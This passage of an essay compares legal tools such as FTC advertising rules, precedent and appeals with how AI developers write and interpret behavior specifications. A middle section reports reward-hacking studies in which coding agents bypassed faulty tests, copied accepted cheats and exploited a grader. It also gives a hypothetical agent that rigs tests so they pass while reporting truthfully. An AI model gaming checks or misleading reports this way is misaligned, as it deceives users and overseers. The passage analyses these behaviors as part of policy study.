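A developer needs to decide early whether a rule against deception covers honest mistakes. The FTC can stop a false advertisement even if the seller believed it. A developer might prefer to cover such mistakes in a separate clause on accuracy, because reducing factual errors requires different training from reducing deception.

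The fixed rule suits reports on completed work because software can compare the report with a log of what the agent did. A fixed rule for "the cheapest" would be harder to write because the number of websites a user expects the agent to check depends on the purchase.

The decided cases would also make automatic rewriting safer. The developer could use the method of He and colleagues to find wordings on which judges agree, but accept only those that lead to the same results as the reviewers' decisions. The developer would then reject a wording that gave the wrong result for the student's debate speech, even if every judge agreed on it.

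For the review, the developer could show the agent's reports to 500 people and ask what they think the agent did. Like the courts, the developer would still have to decide how many misunderstandings are acceptable.

### When agents see an accepted cheat

An agent could obey the fixed rule and still mislead the user. It could change two of the ten tests so that they always pass, run all ten, and truthfully report that it had skipped none. Cigarette makers similarly designed cigarettes to give low readings on the FTC's smoking machine.

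*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a related kind of cheating, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model.

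When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, despite an explicit written prohibition, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Reversing the approval only partly reduced copying. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. One explanation is that the record shows how to cheat as well as whether cheating is allowed. A developer that uses past decisions to guide a model may therefore have to delete bad precedents, though Vaid has not tested whether deletion works.

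Warnings from honest agents were less effective once the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did if it was recorded as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of other agents).

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

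In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that cheating spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded their work, and the method spread within 27 minutes. Although the agents were told not to cheat, 14 percent did, and about a quarter reported the problem.

The experiments show that many agents give more weight to what the checking system accepts than to their instructions. They don't show that models search detailed specifications for loopholes, because these agents broke a rule, whereas firms that practice creative compliance stay within its letter. If a developer's automatic checks cover only the listed examples, a model may learn in training to satisfy the checks and neglect the general clause.

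### How far the comparison holds

The experiments suggest that clearer wording and past decisions can help in AI as well as in law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) presents such legal methods as a complement to other ways of making AI safe. But law developed these methods within institutions that AI developers mostly lack.

In court, each side has a reason to find the weaknesses in the other's argument. When a developer revises a clause in a behavior specification, usually nobody has the job of arguing for the user whom a model misled, or for the business that wanted the answer the model gave. A developer could assign the two sides to different people or models, but it would still choose and instruct them. FTC practice differs less from this than court litigation does, because most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, without an opponent testing its claims in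 court.

Published reasons would be easier to provide. The constitutions used in training have no equivalent of the legislative records that help judges interpret unclear laws, as noted by He and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic now explain many of their choices, but publishing reasoned decisions about real conversations could expose users' private lives. A developer could change the details, much as Feng and colleagues anonymized some of their Reddit questions.

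Developers can find cases more easily than courts can. Courts see only the disputes that someone brings, while a developer can sample millions of conversations or generate difficult ones, as Zhang and colleagues did. Safety measures stopped them from generating many of the most dangerous requests, which left a gap in their collection. A developer that selects its own cases can also avoid embarrassing ones.

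The lack of an independent appeal is harder to fix. A developer writes the specification, decides what it means, trains the model on that interpretation and often grades the result with another of its own models. The FTC also combines several roles, but courts can overrule it, as they did in *POM Wonderful* and *LabMD*.

Retraining is the part of this process least like anything in law. A developer can change the model itself, and with it every copy in use, whereas a regulator has to persuade or threaten a firm, which may then do the minimum. When retraining works, it is far more effective than a fine. However, the firms that resisted the FTC improved the law, because their objections forced courts to explain what it required. A model trained to accept an interpretation is unlikely to produce such objections.

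Human judges also sometimes resist the law. In the car accident case, one state's law limited a badly injured woman's compensation to a third of her loss, and the judges avoided that law more often than they should have. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have been trying to do justice, and that such departures can help the law develop. In Posner and Saran's earlier *Judge AI* (2026), a model deciding a war crimes case also followed precedent more closely than judges did, much like a group of law students. A model that follows rules this closely would apply a badly written clause to millions of people as consistently as a good one.
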